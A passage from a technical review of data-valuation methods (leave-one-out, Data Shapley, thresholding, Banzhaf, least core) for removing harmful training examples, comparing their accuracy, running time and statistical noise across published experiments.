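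Namba and colleagues set τ slightly below zero and chose ε so that τ + ε = 0, which should make the method flag only clearly negative examples. In their experiments, however, they sorted the examples by estimated value and chose the number of deletions on the validation set, so τ directed the sampling but did not determine the deletions. The resulting ranking is less reliable among the most harmful examples. For the neural network on Abalone, deletions by ordinary Shapley value gave about the lowest test error anywhere from 100 to 250 deletions, but thresholding did so only from 200 to 250. A developer who uses thresholding therefore loses more by deleting too few examples.

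### Three changes to the algorithm

Namba and colleagues add a minimum subset size, N_min, and ignore orders in which fewer than N_min examples come before the one they are scoring. Adding one example to a training set of only a few can change the model a lot, which makes the samples noisy. Larger subsets take longer to train on, but fewer samples may be enough.

This restriction also changes what the score measures. In the game with the useful example p, requiring at least one earlier example leaves only p's contribution to g. This raises its score from its Shapley value of −0.075 to +0.05, so p is no longer mistaken for a harmful example. In the game with two harmful duplicates, the same minimum moves each duplicate's score from −0.067 to −0.05, and a minimum of two makes it zero, the same as the LOO score. A high minimum therefore helps prevent the deletion of examples that are harmful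 only in small subsets, but it also hides harmful duplicates.

To save training runs, the algorithm can pull the K arms with the smallest indices in one round. It adds the K examples one at a time in a random order. The "after" model for one example is also the "before" model for the next, so a round takes K + 1 training runs instead of 2K. With K = 50, that is 51 instead of 100.

The breast-cancer experiment used 150 training examples, with K = 50 and N_min = 100. The only 50 consecutive examples with at least 100 before them are the last 50, so every round started from all 100 unselected examples. The scores therefore averaged contributions to subsets of 100 to 149 examples, which makes them a compromise between Shapley values and LOO scores.

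For neural networks, the algorithm also starts each subset's model from one trained on the full training set, rather than from random parameters, and continues training for a few epochs on the subset. For the clothing pictures, this cut the number of epochs from 200 to 20 and the total time from 42 hours to about 8, with almost no difference in accuracy. The shortcut lets examples outside the subset affect the subset's utility through the starting parameters, which could hide some of the harm a bad example does.

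### What the guarantee requires

Namba and colleagues prove that the basic algorithm classifies the examples correctly with high probability if the total number of samples T satisfies

T ≥ (64Nw² / ε²) × ln(N(1 + ln T))

N is the number of training examples. The range w is the largest difference, for any example, between its highest and lowest marginal contributions over all orders, and is at most 2 for accuracy. The probability of failure is then at most 1/(N²(1 + ln T)²). Failure means not flagging any one of the examples with a Shapley value of τ − ε or less, or flagging any with a value of τ + ε or more. Mistakes on examples with values between those limits do not count.

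The breast-cancer experiment had N = 150 and ε = 0.01. With w = 2, the first factor is 384 million and the logarithm is about 8.1, so the theorem requires about 3.1 billion samples. The experiment took one initial sample per example and then 2,500 more, in 50 rounds of 50, which is less than a millionth of the required number.

Part of this gap arises because the theorem is strict, limiting the chance of failure at that T to about one in 12 million. But Locatelli and colleagues' original bound still requires about 1.8 billion samples for a 5% chance of failure. The definition of failure is also strict, since misclassifying one example out of 150 counts as much as misclassifying 50. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) instead minimises the expected number of misclassified arms, which suits cleansing better because one wrong deletion rarely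 matters much.

Namba and colleagues expect the true range w to be far smaller than 2, since one example usually changes a model very little. However, w would have to be below 0.002 for 2,500 samples to satisfy the theorem, and accuracy on 150 validation examples changes in steps of 1/150, or 0.0067. The theorem could therefore apply only if every training example made exactly the same difference to every subset.

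The tolerance also leaves many of the examples that cleansing is meant to find outside the guarantee. With τ = −0.01 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee covers only harmful examples with values of −0.02 or lower, which cause at least three extra validation errors on average. The theorem still holds for the restricted average when a minimum subset size is set, but evaluating several examples together slightly changes the average that the algorithm estimates. Support for the method therefore comes from experiments, in which it roughly matched the test performance of ordinary Shapley scoring in about a tenth of the time.

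### Overfitting the validation set

The procedure uses the validation set both to score the examples and to choose the cut-off. In Namba and colleagues' decision-tree experiment on the Abalone data, this left a larger gap between validation and test error for ordinary Shapley scores than for the other methods. They say such overfitting makes it hard to identify the best number of deletions, and suggest that thresholding avoided overfitting because it uses the validation set much less often.

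The explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate it. Re-scoring LOO after every deletion uses the validation set up to about 500,000 times on this dataset, yet its final test error was 1.678, the same as for thresholding. Ordinary Shapley scoring reached 1.684, and the difference is far smaller than the variation between trials. Overfitting made the validation curve an unreliable measure of the gain, but did little measurable harm to the final model.

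Small validation sets make the choice of cut-off less reliable. With 150 validation examples, a gain of one percentage point over neighbouring cut-offs means only one or two more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance. The German organisation appliedAI, which publishes guides to data valuation, argues that there is no automated way to set the cut-off, because repeated deletion and retraining overfits the evaluation data. It suggests having experts look for patterns in both the low-valued and the high-valued examples. Hara and colleagues also intended their method to suggest examples for people to inspect.

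Automation can still work if the developer scores the examples on one half of the validation set and chooses the number of deletions on the other half. Gains that appeared by chance during scoring then have no particular tendency to reappear when the developer compares cut-offs. However, both steps measure accuracy more coarsely, because with 75 examples in each half a single prediction changes accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

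## Which ranking gives the more accurate model after removal?

The fairest way to compare two rankings is to run the whole cleansing procedure with each and compare the retrained models on the test set, as Namba and colleagues did. Deleting examples by leave-one-out (LOO) score and by Data Shapley value both improved their models, and the two results differed by less than the variation between random splits of the data. Most other researchers have run related tests, such as counting how many wrong labels a ranking finds or measuring how fast accuracy falls when they delete the highest-scored examples. Shapley values have a clearer lead on those tests, but the tests are weaker evidence about cleansing.

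### Finding wrong labels

In the tests described earlier, Ghorbani and Zou found known label errors sooner with Shapley values than with LOO scores, which did little better than random inspection for two of the three models. The training sets were 3,000 emails with 600 wrong labels, 1,000 flower photographs with 100 wrong labels, and 1,000 clothing pictures with 100 wrong labels. They computed the scores using 1,000 separate examples.

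In 2021, Jia, Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test in *Scalability vs. Utility*, using clothing pictures with 10% of the labels flipped. Their three Shapley methods all found the errors sooner than their two leave-one-out methods. The best method computed exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model used in place of the neural network.

They also explain why LOO scores are uninformative for nearest-neighbour models. Sort the training examples by distance from a validation example. Let mᵢ be 1 if example i has the right label and 0 otherwise, and let m′ be the same for the example ranked K + 1. Then

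LOO(i) = (mᵢ − m′) / K if example i is among the K nearest, and 0 otherwise

Deleting one of a validation example's K nearest training examples replaces it in the vote with the next nearest, and deleting any other training example changes nothing. With K equal to 5 and 1,000 training examples, each validation example therefore gives a nonzero leave-one-out score to at most five of them.

Jia and colleagues prove that, for one validation example, the Shapley values of this model correctly predict which of two training examples would add more, on average, to a randomly drawn training set. LOO scores do so only when both examples are among the K nearest. This is a better argument for using Shapley values to decide which data to buy than for using them in cleansing, because cleansing removes examples from a nearly full set. A second theorem covers models trained with differential privacy, which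 limits how much any one example can change the model. It puts an upper limit on each score, and the limit for LOO shrinks faster as the training set grows. Comparing upper limits doesn't prove that the LOO scores themselves are smaller.

A larger test from 2026 suggests that LOO's poor results come partly from the choice of utility. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* reports results for 12 datasets with 5% of labels flipped. Each method flagged the 5% of examples with the lowest scores. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the datasets.

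| Score | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley, soft utility (partial credit for each correct neighbour) | 0.33 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 0.25 |
| Shapley, hard utility (only the result of the vote counts) | 0.20 |
| Banzhaf, hard utility | 0.15 |
| LOO | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.05 |

Influence functions estimate LOO scores, yet they found about three times as many errors as LOO and nearly as many as the best Shapley method. A likely reason is that they measure changes in validation loss, which responds to small shifts in the model, whereas deleting one example rarely changes a vote. Influence functions and LOO may also describe different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the utility.

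Finding more errors did not always lead to a better model in this study. When the experimenters flipped the labels of the lowest-scored examples, the first few flips chosen by soft Shapley values often left accuracy unchanged. Many of those examples had wrong labels, but correctly labelled neighbours outvoted them. The hard scores found fewer wrong labels but raised accuracy more.

### Deleting patients from a disease model

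Ghorbani and Zou also deleted examples and retrained. They used the UK Biobank, a health database of 500,000 people, to predict who would develop breast cancer or skin cancer. For each cancer, they trained a logistic regression with 285 features on 1,000 people, half of whom later received the diagnosis. They used a second group of 1,000 people to compute the scores and a third to measure accuracy. Before any deletions, the models were 68.7% accurate for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer, where guessing would give 50%.

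They removed people from the training data one at a time and retrained the model after each removal. Accuracy rose when they started with the lowest Shapley values and fell when they started with the highest. They repeated both tests with Gradient Shapley, their faster approximation, and report that it also did better than LOO.

This is a real test of cleansing, because accuracy was measured on people whose data played no part in the scoring. The size of the gain is hard to judge, though, because accuracy measured on 1,000 people has a 95% margin of error of about three percentage points. Ghorbani and Zou also present the results as test-set curves, and picking the highest point on one would overstate the gain.

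### Five models on one dataset

Namba and colleagues instead used the validation set to choose how many examples to delete. Their largest comparison used Abalone, a shellfish dataset, with 1,000 examples each for training, validation and testing. They tried five kinds of model, including ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) and boosted trees (a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it). The table gives the mean absolute error on the test set, averaged over ten random splits. Thresholding is their faster method for finding examples with low Shapley values.

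| Model | No deletion | Random deletion | LOO, re-scored every 100 deletions | LOO, re-scored every deletion | Data Shapley | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.739 | 1.740 | 1.689 | 1.678 | 1.684 | 1.678 |
| Support vector regression | 1.626 | 1.625 | 1.596 | 1.577 | 1.595 | 1.595 |
| Ridge regression | 1.617 | 1.616 | 1.567 | 1.563 | 1.568 | 1.562 |
| Neural network | 1.708 | 1.687 | 1.615 | not finished | 1.604 | 1.610 |
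| Boosted trees | 1.645 | 1.654 | 1.627 | 1.619 | 1.595 | 1.595 |

LOO with re-scoring after every deletion gave the lowest error for support vector regression, 1.577 against 1.595 for Data Shapley. Data Shapley was better for boosted trees, 1.595 against 1.619. For the decision tree and ridge regression, the two methods' errors were within 0.006 of each other.

The standard deviations of these averages over the ten trials range from 0.028 to 0.066, so their standard errors are roughly 0.01 to 0.02. If we treat the trials of different methods as independent, LOO's lead for support vector regression is about 1.1 standard errors and Shapley's lead for boosted trees is about 1.3, so neither is good evidence of a real difference. If every method used the same ten splits, comparing them split by split could be more precise, but Namba and colleagues report only the averages and standard deviations.

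The evidence that cleansing itself helps is stronger. Deletion by Shapley value cut the neural network's error by 0.104, or 6%, almost four standard errors. The other four models improved by 0.031 to 0.055, between 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors. Random deletion barely changed the error of those four models but lowered the neural network's by 0.021. A neural network gives slightly different results each time it is retrained, so choosing the best of many retrained networks on the validation set may bring a small gain even when the deletions are random.

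The methods differ much more in running time than in accuracy:

| Model | LOO, re-scored every 100 deletions | LOO, re-scored every deletion | Data Shapley | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 21 seconds | 57 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Support vector regression | 6 minutes | 4.4 hours | 20 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Ridge regression | 17 seconds | 52 minutes | 88 seconds | 9 seconds |
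| Neural network | 1.7 hours | over a week | 13 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Boosted trees | 4 minutes | 6.4 hours | 17 minutes | 100 seconds |

Recomputing LOO scores after every deletion took 13 to 35 times as long as Data Shapley. Recomputing them after every 100 deletions took a tenth to a third as long, and the resulting test error was within 0.011 of Data Shapley's for every model except boosted trees, where it was 0.032 higher. The faster LOO method would have been a reasonable choice for a developer using one of the other four models.

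Two features of the set-up make it hard to attribute these results to the scores alone. First, Namba and colleagues recomputed the LOO scores as they deleted examples but computed the Shapley values only once, so only LOO had the benefit of re-scoring. Second, thresholding departed from the Shapley value for support vector regression and ridge regression, where they required at least 900 earlier examples and evaluated 100 examples per round. Every thresholding score for these models therefore came from subsets of 900 to 999 of the 1,000 training examples, which makes it close to an average of LOO scores. Thresholding's test error was the same as Data Shapley's for support vector regression and 0.006 lower for ridge regression. On this dataset, at least, giving weight to small subsets seems to matter little.

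When Namba and colleagues removed the minimum subset size but kept the running time the same, the error rose for all five models, by 0.007 to 0.019. The differences are small, but they are also consistent with the idea that contributions to large subsets are the best guide to deletion, or at least the least noisy one.

### Three classification datasets

Namba and colleagues ran the same comparison on three classification tasks, using a decision tree for breast cancer, a convolutional neural network for the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, and the language model BERT for articles from the Livedoor news site. The table gives test accuracy. Data Shapley was too slow to finish on two datasets, so they also stopped it after the time that thresholding took.

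| Dataset | No deletion | LOO | Data Shapley, stopped early | Data Shapley | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.903 | 0.919 | 0.916 | 0.929 | 0.929 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.829 | not finished | 0.832 |
| Livedoor | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.734 | not finished | 0.742 |

On the breast cancer dataset, Data Shapley raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points (seven of the 269 test cases), which is almost three standard errors. It beat LOO by one point (about three cases), which is only one standard error. On the other two datasets, the largest gains were at most one point, with seven of 1,000 pictures on Fashion-MNIST and five of 500 articles on Livedoor. The standard deviations there range from 0.6 to 1.9 points, so the differences among the methods could easily be due to chance.

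When limited to the same running time as thresholding, Data Shapley did no better than LOO on any of the three datasets. It did better on breast cancer only in the full run, which took almost ten times as long.

LOO may have done worse on breast cancer than on Abalone because of how Namba and colleagues applied it. For classification, they scored all the examples only once, so LOO lost the benefit of re-scoring that it had on Abalone. They also measured utility as accuracy on only 150 validation examples, which is so coarse that many LOO scores were probably tied at zero. Ties were much less likely on Abalone, where they used a continuous error.

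### Does joint removal require Shapley values?

In experiments by Namba and colleagues, LOO lowered the error for all five models on Abalone and raised accuracy on all three classification datasets. The version that re-scored every 100 deletions came close to Data Shapley on four of the five models, even though it ranked up to 100 examples at a time without regard to how they affect one another. These results don't fit their claim that methods other than Data Shapley do not work well for cleansing because they ignore the effect of removing several examples at once.

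The claim is also doubtful in theory. Shapley values can expose harmful duplicates that LOO scores miss, but adding up either kind of score over a group of examples does not give the effect of deleting the group.

### Deleting the best examples and deleting the worst

Much of the evidence in favour of Shapley-based scores comes from a different test, in which researchers delete the highest-scored examples first, retrain, and count a steep fall in accuracy as a success. Such a fall shows that the score can find useful examples, but not that the lowest-scored examples are harmful or that deleting them would raise accuracy.

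Suppose a training set has 100 examples and the model's accuracy is 0.80. Five of the examples are crucial, and deleting any one of them costs 0.04. Another five are harmful, and deleting any one of them gains 0.01. The other 90 make no difference, and the effects simply add up. Ranking A puts the five crucial examples at the top and the rest in random order. Ranking B puts the five harmful examples at the bottom and the rest in random order. The average results are:

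| Ranking | All data | Five highest deleted | Five lowest deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Ranking A would beat ranking B in a test that deletes the best examples first, even though A is useless for removing harmful examples and B finds all of them. B would look no better than chance in that test.

Deleting the examples ranked best can show a difference between two rankings even on a dataset with no harmful examples, because losing useful examples lowers accuracy on any dataset. Deleting the examples ranked worst can raise accuracy only by as much as the harmful ones were lowering it.

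The 2026 study of nearest-neighbour models deleted only the highest-scored examples in its removal test. Hard Banzhaf and Shapley scores were often the best in this test, and the soft Shapley scores did somewhat worse. Influence functions performed poorly, although they came second at finding wrong labels.

Deleting the worst examples first is closer to cleansing, but the result depends on which part of the accuracy curve a researcher looks at. Jia and colleagues deleted up to 40% of the Adult census records in this way and retrained a small neural network. Shapley methods kept accuracy higher than LOO methods did, within a range of about 72% to 78%. Jia and colleagues call this data summarisation, which aims to shrink a dataset without losing much accuracy. A ranking can do well at this by putting redundant examples at the bottom, even if none of them is harmful. A ranking succeeds at cleansing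 only if accuracy rises above its starting point at some stage of the deletion.

They also trained on one collection of handwritten digits and tested on another, then swapped the two. Keeping only the training examples with positive LOO scores lowered accuracy in one of the two directions, while keeping only those with positive Shapley values raised it in both.

### Class-wise Shapley

Schoch, Xu and Ji proposed Class-wise Shapley in 2022 for classification problems. They had noticed that a training example can raise overall accuracy while making the model worse on the example's own class, as a mislabelled example might. Their utility penalises this:

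utility = a_in × exp(a_out)

Here a_in is the number of correct predictions on validation examples of the same class as the training example, divided by the size of the whole validation set, and a_out is the same for all other classes. Suppose a validation set has 100 examples, and the model correctly predicts 40 from the training example's class and 30 from the other classes. After adding the training example, it correctly predicts 36 from each group. Overall accuracy rises from 70% to 72%, but the class-wise utility falls from 0.540 to 0.516.

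To score an example, the method draws a random set of training examples from the other classes and holds it fixed. It then computes the example's Shapley value among the training examples of its own class, and averages the result over several hundred draws.

Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation*, repeated the original experiments on nine datasets and added two scores, the Banzhaf value and the least core. Most datasets had 500 training examples, 500 for scoring and 2,000 for testing. In all their published removal results, they delete the highest-scored examples first.

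With logistic regression, Banzhaf values produced a sharper early fall in accuracy than Class-wise Shapley on eight of the nine datasets, while needing only about a hundredth as many training runs. The exception was Covertype, which has seven classes of very unequal size. When Semmler and de Benito Delgado used the logistic regression scores to delete examples from a boosted-tree model's training set, most methods caused almost no early fall in accuracy on four of the nine datasets.

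The order changed when 20% of the labels were flipped and the scores were used to find the errors. Banzhaf values did poorly, Class-wise Shapley did better, and ordinary Data Shapley matched or beat Class-wise Shapley on most datasets. Class-wise Shapley was clearly ahead only on the two with the most imbalanced classes. Beta Shapley, with most of its weight on small subsets, did much worse than ordinary Shapley, although Kwon and Zou found the opposite in their own flipped-label tests.

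Semmler and de Benito Delgado also tested whether Class-wise Shapley's successes are explained by the situation that motivated it, in which examples help overall accuracy but hurt their own class. Several datasets contained many such examples, but the method's advantage was not clearly larger on those datasets. Its results therefore support using it when classes are very unequal, and for finding wrong labels or useful examples, but they are not direct evidence that deleting the lowest-scored examples gives a better model.

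### The least core

The least core is an alternative to the Shapley value from the same branch of game theory. A subset S has a shortfall of ε if the scores of its members add up to V(S) − ε. The least core consists of all score assignments that add up to V(D) and make the largest shortfall as small as possible. Several assignments can achieve this, so a method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

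*Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with four useful players, who contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors, who contribute 5 each. A bonus of 60 is added only if all four useful players are present and neither distractor is. With all six players, the utility is 50. Removing one distractor lowers it to 45, but removing both raises it to 100.

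| Player | LOO score | Shapley value | Least core (Kera and colleagues' version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, contributes 6 | 6 | 7 | 13.5 |
| Useful, contributes 8 | 8 | 9 | 15.5 |
| Useful, contributes 12 | 12 | 13 | 19.5 |
| Useful, contributes 14 | 14 | 15 | 21.5 |
| Each distractor | 5 | 3 | −10 |

If the players are training examples and a developer deletes those with negative scores, both distractors would stay under LOO or Shapley scoring. Under the least core, the developer would delete both and double the utility. The Shapley value does not reflect the harm because a distractor helps in most subsets and hurts only in a few valuable ones.

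This advantage depends on knowing the utility of nearly every subset. In games with 10 or 14 players, Kera and colleagues measured how well each score separated distractors from other players, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With every subset available, their version of the least core scored 1.00 and the Shapley value scored 0.79. With a tenth of the subsets, the figures fell to 0.86 and 0.55. A training set of 1,000 examples has so many subsets that any feasible sample covers almost none of them.

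They then scored real training examples using samples of 5,000 to 50,000 subsets. They deleted up to 35% of the data, starting from the top of the ranking in one test and from the bottom in the other. The table compares their least-core scores with Shapley values on the first of their two datasets, with accuracy averaged over the range of deletions.

| Subsets sampled | Highest-scored deleted: extra fall in accuracy | Lowest-scored deleted: extra accuracy kept |
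|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 10,000 | 4.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 25,000 | 4.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50,000 | 3.2 points | 0.4 points |

When Kera and colleagues deleted the best examples, the least core's lead was six to forty times as large as when they deleted the worst. With 5,000 subsets, the 95% confidence interval for its lead on the worst examples included zero. On their other dataset, photographs of dogs and fish, the lead was 0.3 to 0.6 points for the best examples and at most 0.3 for the worst. They did not include LOO in this test. The figures compare the two rankings only with each other, so they don't show whether either one produced a more accurate model than training on all the data.

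## How much of a score is noise?

Every score is an estimate with several sources of error. The validation set is finite, neural network training is random, Shapley-based methods sample only some subsets of the training data, and the analyst makes debatable choices, such as which metric to use. More training runs reduce the error from random training and subset sampling, but not the error from a small validation set or the choice of metric.

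### The validation set

With 1,000 validation examples, accuracy changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points. A leave-one-out score that uses accuracy is therefore a multiple of 0.001, and is zero whenever the deletion changes no predictions or corrects as many as it breaks. Many examples tie at zero, and their order in the ranking is arbitrary.

The validation examples are also only a sample of the cases the model will face. If the model's true accuracy is 90%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

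√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) = 0.0095

This is 0.95 points, more than the 0.7 points that was the best gain Namba and colleagues found on the clothing pictures. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take 90,000 validation examples.

Comparing two models on the same examples gives a tighter estimate of the difference between them, because the examples that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose a deletion corrects b predictions and breaks c others among m validation examples. The gain in accuracy is (b − c)/m, and its standard error is

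√(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 examples right before cleansing and 910 of the same examples right after. If the deletions corrected 15 predictions and broke 5, the standard error of the one-point gain is 0.45 points. Measuring the two models on separate sets of 1,000 examples would give a standard error of 1.3 points, too large to detect the gain. Using the same examples reduces the standard error less when the models disagree more. If the deletions had corrected 60 predictions and broken 50, the gain would still be one point, but its standard error would be 1.05 points.

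A single deletion usually changes very few predictions, so even a paired comparison rarely distinguishes an individual LOO score from noise. If a deletion changes three predictions and corrects all of them, the three changes would still go in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. Significance at the usual 5% level requires at least six changes, all in one direction, which means a score of at least 0.006 in magnitude. Even then, about one in twenty harmless examples could reach significance by chance if enough predictions changed. Using validation loss instead of accuracy avoids the ties.

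Shapley values rarely tie, since they average over many subsets. But the models trained on those subsets are all evaluated on the same validation examples, so averaging does not remove the error from having too few of them.

Errors in the validation inputs can also push many scores in the same direction. When Shen and colleagues added noise to validation examples near the boundary between two classes, it mostly shrank the spread of the nearest-neighbour Shapley values. Noise added away from the boundary mostly reduced the number of training examples with positive values. A rule that deletes every example with a negative score would therefore delete more of the data when the validation set is noisy. Shen and colleagues propose a correction that restores the original spread and share of positive values, and it worked well on six real datasets. However, the correction needs scores from a clean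 validation set as its reference, and a developer who had those scores could use them directly.

### Random starting points and batches

Two training runs on the same data give different neural networks if their starting parameters or the order of their batches differ. Let σ be the standard deviation of the utility across such runs. A LOO score from one run with the example and one without has a random error of σ√2, and averaging T runs of each kind reduces the error to σ√(2/T). For a true effect δ to be twice the error, T must be about 8σ²/δ². If σ is 0.5 points and δ is 0.01 points, each score needs 20,000 runs without the example.

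Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how often one training image's effect can be distinguished from this randomness. They used 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 500 training images from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they trained a small convolutional network ten times with the image and ten times without it, and kept the last five versions of the parameters from each run. They tested whether the average change in loss on each test image differed from zero. A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least as large as the one observed if the training image had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

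The p-values averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10 when the starting parameters varied, and 0.025 and 0.487 when only the batches varied. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 under pure chance, so 0.692 suggests that the test is imperfect and that its p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as exact probabilities.

Scores were noisier for larger networks. The next table gives the average p-values for three networks when only the batches varied. Its first figure differs from the one above because the CIFAR-10 runs here kept only the final parameters.

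| Network | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional network | 0.025 | 0.623 |
| Three-layer convolutional network | 0.370 | 0.687 |
| Pretrained vision transformer, partly retrained | 0.786 | 0.777 |

The vision transformer had about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network, so parameter count alone does not explain its noisier scores.

Nguyen and colleagues found that pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect were rare, and they recommend trusting the scores only for those pairs. A cleansing score averages over the whole validation set, which should cancel some of the noise in individual predictions. But a typical training set is much larger than 500 examples, so each example's effect is smaller.

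Sharing the randomness between runs reduces the error, for the same reason that sharing validation examples does. If the utilities with and without the example have a correlation of ρ across seeds, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 cuts the number of runs needed to a tenth. *LoRIF* (2026) scored 50 of 1,024 text sequences this way. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left one out, all with the same starting parameters and batches. This took 2,550 runs, and scoring all 1,024 sequences would take 51,250. Sharing seeds is helpful but not essential, since *Distributional Training Data Attribution* averaged over many independent seeds instead.

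*f-INE* (2025) accounts for the randomness by defining an example's influence as how easily one can tell the distribution of results with the example from the distribution without it. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the seed, because they consider the variation between seeds impossible to attribute to the data. Fixing the seed is reasonable for explaining an existing model, but when cleaning data, a deletion that helps under only one seed is of little use to a developer who will retrain with new data next month.

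### Data Banzhaf and the safety margin

Wang and Jia recommend the Banzhaf value for its robustness to randomness in training, which they measure with a quantity called the safety margin. They consider pairs of training examples i and j for which the difference in utility, V(S with i) − V(S with j), averages at least τ at every subset size. The average is over all subsets S of a given size that contain neither example. The safety margin is the smallest change to the utilities of all 2ⁿ subsets that can reverse the order of such a pair, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each utility.

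| Score | Safety margin | Relative to LOO, 10 examples | Relative to LOO, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | τ | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | τ(n − 1) / √(Σ 1/C(n − 2, k − 1)), summed over k from 1 to n − 1 | 5.8 | 70 |
| Banzhaf | τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) | 16 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

LOO has the smallest margin because the order of i and j depends on only two utilities, V(D without i) and V(D without j). Moving each by τ/2 closes the gap. This change has size τ/√2, so the published LOO margin is slightly too large. The other two margins are too large by the same factor, so the comparison still holds. The Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any semivalue because it weights all subsets equally, which leaves no higher-weight subset for an adversary to exploit.

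The safety margin does not account for how many training runs each score needs. An exact Banzhaf value averages over 2ⁿ utilities, while LOO uses n + 1. Training 2ⁿ models is infeasible even for n = 100, so the advantage in practice depends on how efficiently a method uses a limited number of training runs.

In their main stability experiment, Wang and Jia scored 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them mislabelled, with 50,000 sampled subsets for each method. They trained a network on each subset with five different seeds, which gave five versions of every score. The average rank correlation between versions was 0.001 for LOO, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf.

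Much of this gap arises because Banzhaf scores reuse every training run for every image. For 2,000 images, 50,000 runs cover only 25 random orders, so each Shapley value averages 25 differences and has a seed error of about 0.28σ. LOO has about the same error, since 50,000 runs allow about 25 repeats of each of its 2,001 training sets. Each Banzhaf score uses all 50,000 runs, about half with the image and half without it, so its seed error is about 0.009σ. The five versions also shared the same subsets, so the correlations don't include the error from sampling subsets.

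A stable ranking did not always find more wrong labels. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets, flagged the lowest-scored 10% of examples and computed the F1 score. Flagging examples at random would give an F1 score of 0.10. The table averages their results separately for the four largest datasets and for the other nine, which had 200 examples each.

| Score | Four largest datasets | Nine small datasets |
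|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Shapley | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| LOO | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Banzhaf scores did better on the large datasets, where 100,000 sampled subsets covered few orderings of the examples. Shapley scores did better on the small datasets, where the same number of subsets covered 500 orderings. Leave-one-out scores were close to random on both.

Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, found that Banzhaf is not always the most stable score either. They studied a family of scores in which each other example joins the subset with probability w. Setting w to 0.5 gives the Banzhaf value, and setting it to 1 gives LOO. In their model of the noise, the variance of a subset's utility is multiplied by σ₂₂ for each example in the subset and by σ₁₁ for each example left out. The most robust choice is

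w* = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂)

where σ₁₂ describes how the noise in different subsets is related. If σ₁₁ equals σ₂₂, then w* is 0.5. If larger subsets are noisier, with σ₂₂ = 3, σ₁₁ = 1 and σ₁₂ = 0, then w* is 0.25, which puts more weight on small subsets. Their experiments found no single score that was best on every dataset.

### FreeShap and the sign of a score

A score can also change when the rest of the training set changes. In *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) keep one example fixed and redraw the other n − 1 from the same source. They call an example consistently harmful if its expected marginal contribution is negative at every subset size, and consistently helpful if that contribution is never negative. A scoring method is β-robust for such an example if the score has the wrong sign with probability β.

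By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that a score's sign differs from its mean's is at most the score's variance divided by the square of its mean. Over five redrawn training sets, one film-review sentence had a Shapley value of 0.45 ± 0.23 and a leave-one-out (LOO) score of 0.23 ± 1.52, both in thousandths. The bound is 0.26 for the Shapley value. For LOO it is 44, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

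Wang and colleagues prove that the Shapley limit is never higher than the LOO limit, assuming that an example's expected effect shrinks as the subset grows and that the variance of its contribution to the largest subsets is at least as high as the average over all sizes. This makes it plausible that Shapley is more robust, but it does not prove that the probability itself is lower.

They then placed each of 50 training examples in five redrawn training sets, using the language model BERT. The table gives the share of examples whose five scores did not all have the same sign. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews, MRPC contains pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases, and RTE contains pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second.

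| Score and training-set size | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO, 500 examples | 86% | 98% | 96% | 86% |
| Shapley, 500 examples | 30% | 18% | 28% | 56% |
| LOO, 1,000 examples | 38% | 100% | 92% | 98% |
| Shapley, 1,000 examples | 50% | 28% | 36% | 54% |
| LOO, 2,000 examples | 90% | 100% | 90% | 78% |
| Shapley, 2,000 examples | 46% | 44% | 48% | 66% |

Five coin tosses include both heads and tails 94% of the time, so in most cases the signs of the LOO scores were about as consistent as coin tosses. Shapley signs were more consistent in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but they still disagreed for about half the examples in the largest training sets. Consistent signs can also be wrong. If a score were positive for every example, its signs would be perfectly consistent, but it would identify no examples to delete.

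Estimating Shapley values by retraining BERT thousands of times would be too slow, so Wang and colleagues replace the retraining with a calculation they call FreeShap. Fine-tuning usually changes a pretrained model's parameters only slightly, so the model's output changes roughly in proportion to them. The similarity of two inputs can then be measured by multiplying together the gradients of the model's outputs for each, which gives a matrix K called the empirical neural tangent kernel. For a subset S with inputs X and labels Y, the prediction for a new input x is

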